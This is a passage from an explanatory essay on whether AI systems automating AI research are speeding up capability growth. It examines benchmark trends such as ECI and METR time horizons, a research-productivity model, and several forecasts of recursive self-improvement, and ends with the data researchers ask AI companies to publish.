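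Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any self-sustaining acceleration to appear first in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics. For broad abilities to accelerate too, each gain in algorithmic efficiency must keep improving them at a similar rate. They think this is likely because ECI has risen steadily as computation has grown by many orders of magnitude. However, ECI consists of benchmarks with checkable answers, so it is a weak guide to the abilities that are hardest to check. Even so, they point out that a narrow system might discover a method that improves a wider range of abilities, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

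### What a steady trend can show

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, show strong evidence of acceleration. Anthropic says the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

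The timing of this acceleration makes it poor evidence for recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which appeared when Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so a new method that people found is a more likely cause than automated research. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that some of the acceleration may not be real. Developers and test designers respond to each other, so ECI and the time horizon may share the same distortion instead of confirming each other.

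Since then, AI systems have taken over much more of the work, but growth in ECI has not clearly sped up again. ECI rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 17 points a year. The 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 took at most 19 months, which is at least 10 points a year. These comparisons involve different companies and are too rough to show a slowdown, but neither suggests the pace is rising.

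Meanwhile, the inputs to AI research have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year the number of staff at the leading laboratories doubles or triples and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. A skeptic might conclude that returns are diminishing, since growing inputs bring only the same yearly gain.

This is correct in the sense that research productivity is falling if efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. But as with Moore's law, r can still be 1 or more. The straight line also comes from the ECI scale. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, the response that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that ECI rises about 17 points a year. Exponential growth in computation and efficiency should produce steady ECI growth, so steady growth does not show that either is becoming less useful.

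A steady trend is better evidence about how much AI has added to research so far. Suppose r is 1, λ is 0.5, and AI systems multiplied total research effort by four over 19 months, on top of its usual growth. Under Jones's equation, efficiency would be growing about 54 percent faster by the end, and ECI would be gaining about 4 points a year more than before. That change should be visible before long. If people worked four times as fast but total research effort rose only 1.6-fold, because computing power limited them, ECI would be gaining only about 1 extra point a year, which is too small a change to detect in the index.

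So the trend counts against a fourfold rise in total research effort, but not against a fourfold speed-up of the researchers' own work. Even the first conclusion is provisional, because Anthropic's staff gave the fourfold estimate for a model they had only recently begun to use, and discoveries made with its help will affect ECI only after the company trains and releases later models.

The choice of index may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compares Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's. He could not get a clear explanation of why they differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and other tasks that AI agents carry out, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely because he thinks agents' programming skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.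 This is reasonable for early warning, but an index that favors the most automated skills could also show an acceleration that never spreads to other abilities.

### What researchers expect next

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance that progress, measured by effective compute (training computation combined with algorithmic efficiency), would become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

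Clark's figure and the superforecasters' could both be right. Clark predicted automation, while the survey asked about acceleration, and an automated laboratory can still be short of chips or run out of easy ideas. The forecasts were also made nine months apart, and AI agents improved a great deal in between, so the same forecasters might now give higher numbers.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a later and more gradual effect. If the current trend continues, AI systems will have time horizons of about six months in early 2028. The post suggests that this would probably be enough to make research inside AI companies about twice as fast, and that only then would the trend in capabilities begin to bend upward. On this view, even people who believe an acceleration is coming should expect no visible sign of it in 2026. If horizons reach six months and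 research does not speed up, the case for a strong feedback loop will be much weaker.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the same discoveries. In August 2026, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year, an estimate that METR calls extreme. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek looked at how much computing power people had used on the nanoGPT speedrun for so little result, and concluded that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". AI may affect mathematics and algorithm design differently, in which case both men could be partly right.

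Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They ask AI companies to publish three kinds of data that would help settle the question: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. They also propose a randomized trial of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. The trial would directly measure how research effort responds to capability, replacing the 9 percent figure they had to infer from a poll.
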